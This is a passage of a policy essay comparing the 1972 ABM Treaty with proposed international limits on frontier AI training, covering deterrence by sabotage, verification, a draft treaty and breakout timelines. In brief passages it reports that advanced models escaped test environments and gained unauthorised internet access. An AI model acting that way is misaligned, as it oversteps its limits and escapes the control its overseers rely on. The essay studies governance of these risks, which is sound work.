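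Delaney argues that the United States might then back down, because most Americans care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and because China would probably be willing to limit its own AI projects in return. But a president might not want to look weak, and might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" without following through. MAIM would work best if the United States could present a slowdown as its own decision, made for its own safety.

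### A hard case: the underground bank

Suppose country B's satellites see country A digging a large underground site with its own power lines and cooling equipment. A's government says that a bank is building a data centre there to keep its records safe. Banks have good reasons to do this, but the government might say the same thing to hide an AI project.

Electricity supply would be B's best clue, because training the most capable models takes far more power than keeping accounts. But A could add more power later, and a company that rents computers to many banks might need as much as an AI company.

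Suppose A has twenty such sites and one of them hides a bid for superintelligence. B's intelligence services suspect a real project 90 per cent of the time and a harmless site 10 per cent of the time. On average, they will suspect 0.9 real projects and 1.9 harmless ones. If they suspect a particular site, the chance that they are right is 0.9 ÷ 2.8, or about 32 per cent.

B's leaders might attack anyway. If they think that sabotage would work and that missing a real project would be ten times as bad as attacking a harmless site, they have reason to attack any site with more than a one in eleven chance, or about 9 per cent, of being dangerous. If they think it would be twenty times as bad, the threshold falls below 5 per cent. Each site already has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous before they collect any intelligence, so they would have reason to attack all twenty. The higher the stakes,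 the less evidence B needs, so a threat that depends on detection becomes more dangerous as people become more afraid.

Inspections would improve B's information. If they cut B's false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, a suspected site would be a real project about 83 per cent of the time. A might still refuse them because banks keep their customers' affairs private and governments have other secrets, so B could not treat a refusal as proof of a project.

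A limited attack also might not send the message B intended. If the site did belong to a bank, even minor sabotage might stop people from using their money, and A would see an unprovoked attack on its financial system. Fortification, which Hendrycks and Khoja regard as a sign of hostile intent, is weak evidence of it because banks and other businesses also build underground.

A formal agreement could make the sign more reliable. If A and B had both promised to keep every data centre with more than a set electricity supply on the surface, B would not need to know who owned this one or what it was for, because any underground site over the limit would break the agreement. The ABM Treaty limited radars in a similar way, but its exceptions for radars with certain purposes gave the Soviet Union its cover story at Krasnoyarsk.

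A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that one state could impose such a rule without an agreement by threatening to sabotage any large underground data centre. But A would not have accepted the rule, so it might not see building one as a provocation. The agreement would also do little about a project that A split among many small sites, if engineers learned to train the most capable models that way.

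### Protecting data centres instead

Some later proposals recommend nearly the opposite of MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make such attacks less rewarding by hardening, hiding and dispersing their data centres. He calls this "Resilient Equilibrium". *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the industry more resilient, and also draws on the Cold War.

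Both sides of this debate can appeal to the same history. Hendrycks and colleagues treat data centres like cities, which the ABM Treaty left exposed. Mazarr treats them more like retaliatory forces, which governments made hard to destroy. If superintelligence could quickly disarm a rival, fortifying a data centre would protect a first-strike weapon, so leaving it exposed would be safer. If AI improves gradually and mostly strengthens the economy, leaving a data centre exposed would only tempt an attacker.

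Leaving data centres open to sabotage would also expose them to more attackers than the ABM Treaty did cities. Going without interceptors left cities vulnerable only to the few countries with long-range missiles, but weak computer security also lets in criminals, terrorists and smaller states. Delaney observes that someone who preferred MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of security, so that rivals could see their work and would not need to use missiles. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by contrast, recommends a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI, with sanctions and other penalties for states that attempt it.

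Hendrycks and colleagues can reduce this conflict by allowing strong protection against thieves while leaving data centres above ground. But that protection would also remove some of the visibility and milder sabotage that their plan depends on, so rivals would have to rely more on inspections or open attack.

Mazarr's plan has the opposite weakness. He admits that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, and that leaders might turn to violence if they saw a single threshold approaching. Hidden and dispersed projects would then be harder to inspect, and a frightened government would know less about what it was attacking. A country could keep its data centres exposed for now and bury them later, but construction might take too long if AI progress sped up suddenly.

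## Why restraint may not carry over to a general-purpose technology

Unlike an ABM system, which had only one use, AI is a general-purpose technology that people use across most of the economy, like electricity or computers. A data centre that worries a rival government also has ordinary customers, who use its models to write software, answer letters or look for new drugs.

Some critics think this difference rules out AI arms control altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. They point out that the same model could help a lawyer, a fraudster and a protein scientist on a single day, and an inspector would see no change in what the owner possessed.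 They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the paper that makes both points.

A 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the news site Minval published in Russian, takes a milder position. It favours regulating AI, and soon, but warns that the history of nuclear weapons offers no ready-made model. Together the two pieces raise five differences between ABM systems and AI:

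| | ABM systems around 1970 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian value | Almost none | Software, research, medicine and much else |
| Cost of giving it up | Saved public money | Lost revenue and slower growth |
| Owners | Two governments | Mostly private companies |
| Telling dangerous uses from harmless ones | Usually possible from satellites | Difficult, because one model can do both |
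| Who had to comply | Two governments | Several governments and many developers |

### What each side would give up

Both governments saved money by limiting ABM systems. When Nixon announced Safeguard in March 1969, he estimated it would cost $6–7 billion to install, less than 1 per cent of that year's American GDP. Few people outside the defence industry lost income when the programme shrank.

AI brings in money, and companies are investing far more in it. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres for AI. That is more than 2 per cent of annual American output. Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios reported that OpenAI's was near $70 billion in late September, though both reports relied on unnamed sources. According to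 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months.

A limit on new models would cost less than these figures suggest, because companies could keep selling the models they already have. Customers' gains are also uneven. McKinsey found in August 2026 that 37 per cent of firms reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. Investment announcements can also overstate actual spending. Dodge and Hochberg note that Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project announced in January 2025, has spent much less than its sponsors promised.

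A limit on frontier AI would mainly prevent future improvements, and nobody knows what those would be worth. But investors have paid for data centres because they expect better models, and governments expect those models to bring growth and military strength. The writer Sebastian Mallaby describes an "AI trilemma" in which American policymakers have to encourage innovation, prevent a security catastrophe and reassure an anxious public (Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Trilemma*).

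In 1972, officials who wanted to cut spending and officials who believed in mutual vulnerability could both support a limit on ABM systems, but an official who cares mostly about economic growth has good reason to oppose a limit on AI.

### Telling weapons from products

Every modern arms control treaty has limited something with at least some civilian use. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked why governments manage to limit some of these technologies but not others. They studied 24 military technologies, from early firearms to drones, and rated each on two features.

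Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship has thick armour and large guns, so it is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look like civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Long-range rockets do little besides carry warheads or satellites, while ships do many jobs.

When a technology is hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look more closely. When it is widely used, they learn more secrets by looking. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect arms control to be hardest when both are true, in what they call the "dead zone":

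| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since the 1970s) | Satellites, spies or restricted inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to distinguish | Intrusive inspections (nuclear fuel plants) | Dead zone (drones, cyber weapons, spacecraft since the 1970s) |

The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites and failed each time, although they signed agreements on missiles in those years. One obstacle was that a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration also told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites.

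Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems will probably look alike from outside, and governments will not want to show rivals the inner workings of software they use almost everywhere. But they are extrapolating from other cases, and only five technologies in their study were in the dead zone. The study also left out technologies that improve weapons but are not weapons themselves, such as electricity and microprocessors, and Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as one of these.

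A technology can also become easier to limit. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme and its nuclear forces, so the Americans asked for extensive inspections as part of a missile freeze, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s ICBMs stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from open pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this change did more than better satellites to make SALT possible, though Vaynman had credited satellites in an earlier article with Andrew Coe. Under either explanation, an agreement on AI may become possible if developers separate the dangerous work from the rest or governments find better ways to monitor it.

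### When inspections reveal too much

That earlier article, Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explains why a government might refuse inspections even if it intended to keep its promises. Suppose country B promises country A not to build a certain weapon. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret effort would succeed within a year, and *τ* the chance that A would detect an effort that had not yet succeeded. Let *G* be what B would gain by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished, and *S* the most that A can offer B for keeping the deal. Leaving out the cost of the secret effort, B has no reason to cheat if

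[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG*.

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, since A ends the deal if it detects the effort or if the weapon appears. The right side is the gain B can expect from cheating. If *G* is four times *S* and the effort has a 10 per cent chance of success each year, A needs at least a one in three chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, A needs at least a three in four chance.

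A government would need years to build a national missile defence, but it might adapt an existing AI model for military use in weeks. A treaty on military uses of AI would therefore need much better monitoring than the ABM Treaty did, because a country could cheat successfully in much less time.

Closer monitoring usually means inspections, and inspectors may learn things that would help A attack or overtake B. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If B could not safely allow more than a 60 per cent chance of detection, the deal would work only in the slower case.

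Iraq, for example, had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the people who protected him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons. An AI company with nothing to hide might similarly refuse to show foreign inspectors its code because they could copy it.

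Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the 1980s the Americans proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere, at any time, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they proposed access to a single factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type but reveal nothing about the others. An equivalent for AI might record how much computing power a training run used without exposing the model.

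### Private owners and many developers

The American and Soviet governments could carry out the ABM Treaty by giving orders to their own armed forces. Private companies develop most frontier AI with their investors' money, so a government would need to pass and enforce a law to keep a similar promise. According to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each have a power like an American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because one person can decide to release a model that others could use to harm millions.

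However, governments already regulate private nuclear power plants. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recounts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an American AI regulator modelled on the one for those plants. Private chemical companies also influenced the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons. They pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, and governments still reached an agreement.

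In Coe and Vaynman's model, private ownership can make inspections easier, because a civilian factory with no role in national security holds fewer military secrets than an army base. That advantage disappears if the armed forces also use the data centre being inspected.

LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. An American promise to limit training would mean little if no American law bound the companies. Organisers of a new initiative on AI arms control want companies to help design the rules, according to Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026). The companies' expertise would be useful, but a company that helped write the limits would have reason to favour ones that hurt its competitors more.

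The number of developers is another problem. In 1972 two governments could settle the matter between them, but many American and Chinese companies now develop advanced models. A finished model is also much easier to pass on than an interceptor, because anyone who has the file can copy and adapt it, as Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* notes in its account of the *Foreign Affairs* essay. Once a company has published a model for download, no treaty can recall it.

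Training a new frontier model is harder than copying an old one, and it still depends on advanced chips that few companies can make. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that American and allied control over the most important supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. A small group of governments could therefore limit the newest models for a while, but not control every older one.

### Which differences are decisive

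Private ownership and the number of developers would make a treaty harder to carry out, but governments have dealt with similar problems in other industries. The need to give up some of the technology's benefits and the difficulty of telling its uses apart are more serious problems, particularly in combination.

The United States could tolerate some uncertainty about Soviet compliance with the ABM Treaty because it had given up a system that it doubted would work and that Congress would not fully fund. It stayed in the treaty without ever learning for certain why a Soviet air-defence radar had tracked incoming missiles in 1973 and 1974. A government that accepted a broad limit on AI would give up economic growth and military strength, so it would want to be nearly sure that its rival had done the same, but compliance would be harder to verify than it was under the ABM Treaty.

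Dodge and Hochberg go too far, though, when they write that computing time, trained models and engineers are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". They also want strict controls on exports of chips, cloud services and chip-making tools, to keep advanced AI from China and other rivals. A government that could track chips well enough to deny them to China could use much of the same information to check compliance with a limit on training.

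They admit that the existing export controls leak. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review found that at least eleven Chinese organisations had sought access to such chips through cloud services. Leaks like these would also weaken a treaty.

Their stronger argument is that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could ignore it at home. They also think that China wants an agreement because it is behind. American critics raised much the same worries about the Soviet Union. But Soviet cheating on ABM systems would have shown up as large radars, like the one at Krasnoyarsk, years before the systems could work.

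The *Foreign Affairs* essay also identifies a political obstacle. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported that advanced models escaped test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The reports alarmed officials in Washington, but the incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not yet involved large-scale damage. By contrast, the people who packed a meeting outside Boston to oppose Sentinel could easily imagine a nuclear-armed interceptor in their suburb.

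Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that technology alone does not settle these questions. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*.

### Limiting a narrow slice

Supporters of restraint can accept that a general limit on AI would sacrifice too much and still want to limit narrow parts of it, such as training runs above a certain size or AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. The ABM Treaty also restricted only part of a wider technology, since it allowed air defences but banned giving them the ability to stop long-range missiles.

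Coe and Vaynman's work suggests where to draw such a line. They compare a ban on making the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on assembling bombs. The plants that make the material are large, few and slow, so they are fairly easy to inspect. Assembling a bomb takes little time or space and can look like an ordinary test of explosives. The largest training runs resemble the plants because they need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity for weeks or months, while using a finished model for an attack is more like assembling the bomb.

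Nuclear energy also shows that governments can inspect a technology with both civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs, yet most countries accept inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1967 West German officials feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets for the Soviet Union, but also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

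Vaynman and Volpe think countries accepted nuclear inspections because nuclear energy had few uses, so inspectors learned little about anything else. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is too general for policy to rest on the nuclear comparison. This is a good objection to inspecting AI wherever people use it, but a weaker objection to inspecting a few large training sites, if companies keep those sites separate from the rest of their business.

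The nuclear record is also mixed. The *Foreign Affairs* essay points out that India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb anyway. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. Inspections helped, but some countries held back because they no longer wanted the weapon or could not withstand the pressure.

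A limit based on the size of training runs would also weaken over time. According to a working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026), the computing power a given sum buys may double every 12 to 16 months. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost between about $60 million and $125 million in four years, and many more organisations could afford one. Governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller runs or accept that the limit would not last long.

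Better training methods also make restraint harder by allowing more companies to develop advanced models. DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for less than $6 million. Dodge and Hochberg believe it almost certainly used the output of Western models in that training. If they are right, a limit on the most advanced models would also slow the companies that train on their output, so the number of developers would be less of an obstacle to restraint.

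### The companies' calls for a slower pace

In September 2026 some of the companies that restraint would burden asked for it. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Anthropic committed itself to admitting evaluators without waiting for the others, and that Altman agreed with Amodei about the pace and promised to match that commitment.

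OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation three days earlier, according to Reuters. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. But Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied on 15 September that the whole industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

These calls are evidence that private ownership need not prevent restraint. In the early 1960s, by contrast, magazine advertisements added to the pressure to build Nike Zeus.

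They are weaker evidence of how much companies would lose by restraining themselves. A company loses less if its competitors slow down too, and a leading company might gain if a limit kept others from catching up. Admitting evaluators, the one step that Anthropic took alone, does not by itself slow its work. Still, a government that wanted a limit would start with some support from the industry, and companies that had publicly asked for rules would find it awkward to oppose them later.

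### One training run, three products

Suppose a company in country A spends six months and $1 billion training a model. It turns the model into a coding assistant, a tool that helps chemists discover drugs, and a cyberweapon that finds weaknesses in foreign computer networks for A's armed forces. Country B wants a treaty that stops only the cyberweapon.

A ban on training cyberweapons would not help, because the company trains a single model for six months and adapts it to different customers later. An inspector at the data centre would find no separate weapons project. Even an ordinary coding assistant might serve as a weapon. Dodge and Hochberg recount that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign against about thirty targets. About four of the intrusions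 succeeded.

A ban on automated AI research would run into the same difficulty. A bank's programmers and an AI company's own researchers would use the same coding assistant, so inspectors would have to read the company's internal records to find out how much of the research the assistant was doing. Those records would contain the secrets the company most wanted to protect.

The treaty could instead allow the training and restrict who may use the result. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments may do better to manage behaviour than limit what others possess, though they admit that a government could then respond only after the damage was done. The company could keep the cyberweapon from ordinary customers, but B could not see what A's armed forces did with it on their own computers. The ABM Treaty's exceptions for certain radars also depended on purpose, but the other side could at least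 photograph the radar buildings.

A limit on size would be easier to check, but it would stop all three products. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how much smaller models could do. Suppose the coding assistant and the drug tool would be worth $40 billion to their users over a year, and smaller models could provide 80 per cent of that. A one-year limit would then cost $8 billion. Suppose also that the cyberweapon had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster during that year, and that the limit would remove this risk. The limit would be worth having if the disaster would cost more than $800 billion. If smaller models could provide only 20 per cent of the value, the disaster would have to cost more than $3.2 trillion.

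A smaller model that kept most of the coding ability would probably keep much of the hacking ability too, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model called Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model first. A limit on model size is therefore most useful against abilities that appear only in the largest models, and developers often cannot predict which those will be.

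The drug tool would be the easiest product to keep. The company could train a separate, smaller model mostly on chemical and biological data. That model would learn little about computer networks, though what it did learn might help someone design a poison. Keeping the coding assistant while stopping the cyberweapon would be much harder, because the two need nearly all the same skills.

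## The treaty's articles rewritten for AI

Even a limit that covers only the largest training runs needs rules on checking, complaints and withdrawal. The most complete text so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. They fear that superintelligence could kill everyone, so their terms are stricter than most governments would consider, and they admitted in 2025 that the political will did not exist. Their draft can nevertheless be matched to the ABM Treaty almost article by article:

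| ABM Treaty | Matching clause for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| General ban (Article I) | Neither country develops superintelligence or allows work that leads towards it |
| Numerical limits (III) | No training run uses more than 10²⁴ operations |
| Banned types (V) | No research on training methods or chips that would let developers get round the limit |
| Disguised upgrades (VI) | No large-scale further training of existing models |
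| Checking (XII) | Each country uses its own satellites and spies, and admits inspectors to declared data centres |
| Joint commission (XIII) | A council of the two governments handles complaints |
| Duration and exit (XV) | No expiry date, and withdrawal on 12 months' notice |

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic on a chip, and 10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros.

### The ban and the number

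Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that safely, so they would presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build it. Article I of the ABM Treaty similarly banned radars that could support a national defence, regardless of their owner's intent. The AI presumption would not cover a dangerous system that stayed within the limits.

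The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ABM Treaty mostly prohibited things that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had built. By mid-2025, however, companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit, including DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴.

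Better algorithms would make any fixed computing limit less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train when the agreement starts would take about 1.2 × 10²² four years later. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 advanced Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. A group of 16 would need two years to train the model at the start and nine days by the later date.

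Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing required by a factor of about seven. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the level of computing at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that governments should agree on a ban now because monitoring could become impossible within a few years.

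### Banned types and disguised upgrades

Scher and colleagues want to slow this erosion by restricting research, much as the ABM Treaty banned mobile launchers. The restrictions would cover work on training methods that need far less computing, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier models. But a few people with a new idea may need only ordinary computers, so their work could be harder to detect than the test of a mobile ABM launcher, which had to take place where satellites could see it.

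AI could also help people get around the research ban. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models could do little to advance the forbidden research, so their draft lets companies keep running them. If companies are now close to automating AI research, as leading technologists have warned, inspectors would have to check what people ask the permitted models to do, which would be much more intrusive.

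The ban on disguised upgrades has a similar gap. The closest AI equivalent of turning an anti-aircraft system into a missile defence is further training of an existing model, which the draft caps at 10²³ operations. But a developer can improve a model without training it, for example by finding better ways to instruct it. Scher and colleagues propose regular tests of models trained under the agreement, so that officials can tighten the limits if abilities grow anyway. The Standing Consultative Commission took until 1978 to define one phrase about testing radars, and AI developers would produce new techniques much faster than that.

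### Checking declared and hidden sites

Scher and colleagues borrow the ABM Treaty's promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites or hide things from them. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are calculating. Each country would therefore have 120 days to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move them to sites open to inspection. Inspectors could measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would let a company run existing models but make large-scale training impractical with 2025 methods. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

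Secret sites are harder to deal with. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for three kinds of nuclear agreement. But an earlier system, which focused on declared nuclear facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly built a bomb despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system.

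Baker concluded that checking AI could become about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons if governments prepared ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a small initial system that they could expand quickly. The inspection methods were still missing in late 2025, when Scher and colleagues knew of no significant recent progress on building secure monitoring into chips. They thought this work would take another two to five years, so an agreement signed before it was finished would depend on people inside the data centres.

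*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains why governments might not accept that. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes. With AI, Daley argues, better analysis of chip records would catch more cheating but also reveal more about a rival's methods. The rival would then release less, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use the remaining doubt to demand more inspections.

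Daley considers a smaller agreement, in which each country declares its largest training runs in advance but does not limit them. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories. The agreement would reduce the risk of surprise, and countries would give up less than under a cap. But a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to warn its rival.

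### The joint commission

The AI draft replaces the Standing Consultative Commission with a body that would give a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. It could also receive reports of incidents, such as a model escaping its test environment. These reports would be useful even without a limit on training, but they might also show rivals what a company's models can do, so companies would have a reason to keep them vague.

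A more serious flaw in the draft is that surprise inspections need the consent of every council member. The council would start with only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The ABM commission could not force an inspection either, but a hidden AI project may be less visible than the Krasnoyarsk radar. The draft could instead let an inspection go ahead unless both governments voted to stop it, though military leaders on both sides would probably object.

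### How quickly a country could break out

Large radars gave each side of the ABM Treaty years of warning, but an AI agreement would leave the equivalent equipment in place, since companies would keep using their chips to serve customers. The table applies the drafters' assumptions about chip speed to larger groups of chips, alongside their view of how easily foreign intelligence services could find them:

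| H100 chips or equivalent | Chance of finding the site | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very low | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | Low | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Probably good | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Very good | 3 hours | 4 months |

A hidden group of 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit in under two weeks, and nobody can be confident of finding the chips. But training a model a thousand times larger in any useful time would take a huge site, which a rival would already know about.

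Suppose a country with 100,000 chips in one declared data centre expels the inspectors. It would have to restore fast connections between the chips and bring its research teams back together, which might take a month or two. It could then finish a run of 10²⁷ operations about half a year after the break. With a million linked chips, the run itself would take only 12 days. These rough estimates suggest a warning time of weeks or months instead of years. Scher and colleagues note that scrapping the chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning time to a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

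Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how the warning time would change during a pause. In the main example, one country is six months behind the other when both stop developing more capable models. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, and has less to learn as the gap closes.

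Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. After one year the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7 months. The gap in ability has not changed, but the leader has half as long to notice cheating and respond.

Gan then asks how much checking would deter the follower. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply and 1 if they race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, and 1 if its rival catches it and resumes development. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay when

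*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5, or *p* ≥ 0.32.

Monitoring can therefore work without being nearly certain to catch a cheat. But a 32 per cent chance of catching one within six months takes more monitoring than the same chance within twelve. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to 31.8 months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a pause of five years, which is longer than either period.

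The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan counts the cost of monitoring but not the secrets it might expose. Cheating in the main example wins only a temporary lead, because the original leader still reaches the most advanced AI first once it resumes. But the result is worse for more equal rivals. A follower that began six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too short for the agreement to hold even at the start. Limiting chip production would slow the follower's progress, and Scher and colleagues would let their council impose such limits.

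### Leaving the agreement

Scher and colleagues copy the ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause almost word for word, including the "extraordinary events" that a country must cite. But they double the notice to 12 months and require the departing country to surrender or disable its large groups of chips. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military attack if others had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. The United States owed Russia nothing after leaving the ABM Treaty in 2002. A nuclear power that wanted to leave an AI agreement would probably refuse to hand over its chips, and a government that expected such terms might never join.

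Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks at how an agreement should end if it succeeds. None of the existing treaties Finke surveyed, including the ABM Treaty, specified a point at which it would have done its job. Finke distinguishes conditions for relaxing an agreement, by raising the limit on computing, from conditions for ending it altogether. The paper grades possible conditions by four standards:

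| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events, as in the ABM Treaty | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

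Progress in safety tracks the risk best, but experts do not yet agree on how to measure that progress. An absence of incidents is easier to check, but it is weak evidence that more powerful models are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions. If the governments could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the limits for two years or let them lapse. A country could also withdraw on four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre so far. The short notice would let members respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

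The ABM Treaty's six-month notice period was also short, but the treaty's limits on radars gave a longer warning. Under Finke's terms, a country could prepare a large training run during the four-month notice period and start it the day the period ended. Its rival could do the same, so an announced withdrawal would restart the race without necessarily changing who led it.

Conditions for relaxing its limits might have helped the ABM Treaty. By the late 1990s many American politicians wanted a small national missile defence, but the treaty set no conditions for allowing one. Finke's organisation would give an AI agreement a planned way to loosen its limits as the risks fell. A drawback of the fixed term is that companies expecting the agreement to lapse could spend its last year preparing larger training runs.

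## Parity, détente and the US–Chinese talks of 2026

An agreement on frontier AI would need both the United States and China to sign it, and some analysts doubt that they will while one is clearly ahead. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column for the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, claims that two rivals have limited a strategically critical technology only when they already had roughly equal power, or when one had concluded that it could not win and preferred to lock in its disadvantage. The column counts the ABM Treaty as an example because the treaty set the same limits for both countries.

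### How equal the rivals were in 1972

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in their long-range forces taken as a whole, but the United States was well ahead in missile defence, the technology that the treaty restricted. It signed anyway, partly because Congress would not pay for a national system and partly because it wanted a limit on Soviet missiles in return.

The timing fits the parity claim better. In 1967, when a freeze would have preserved the American lead in missiles, Kosygin would not set a date for talks. By 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in ICBMs, and that year it endorsed strict limits on missile defences. But in those years Moscow also cut back the A-35 and Washington started building Safeguard, so parity was not the only change.

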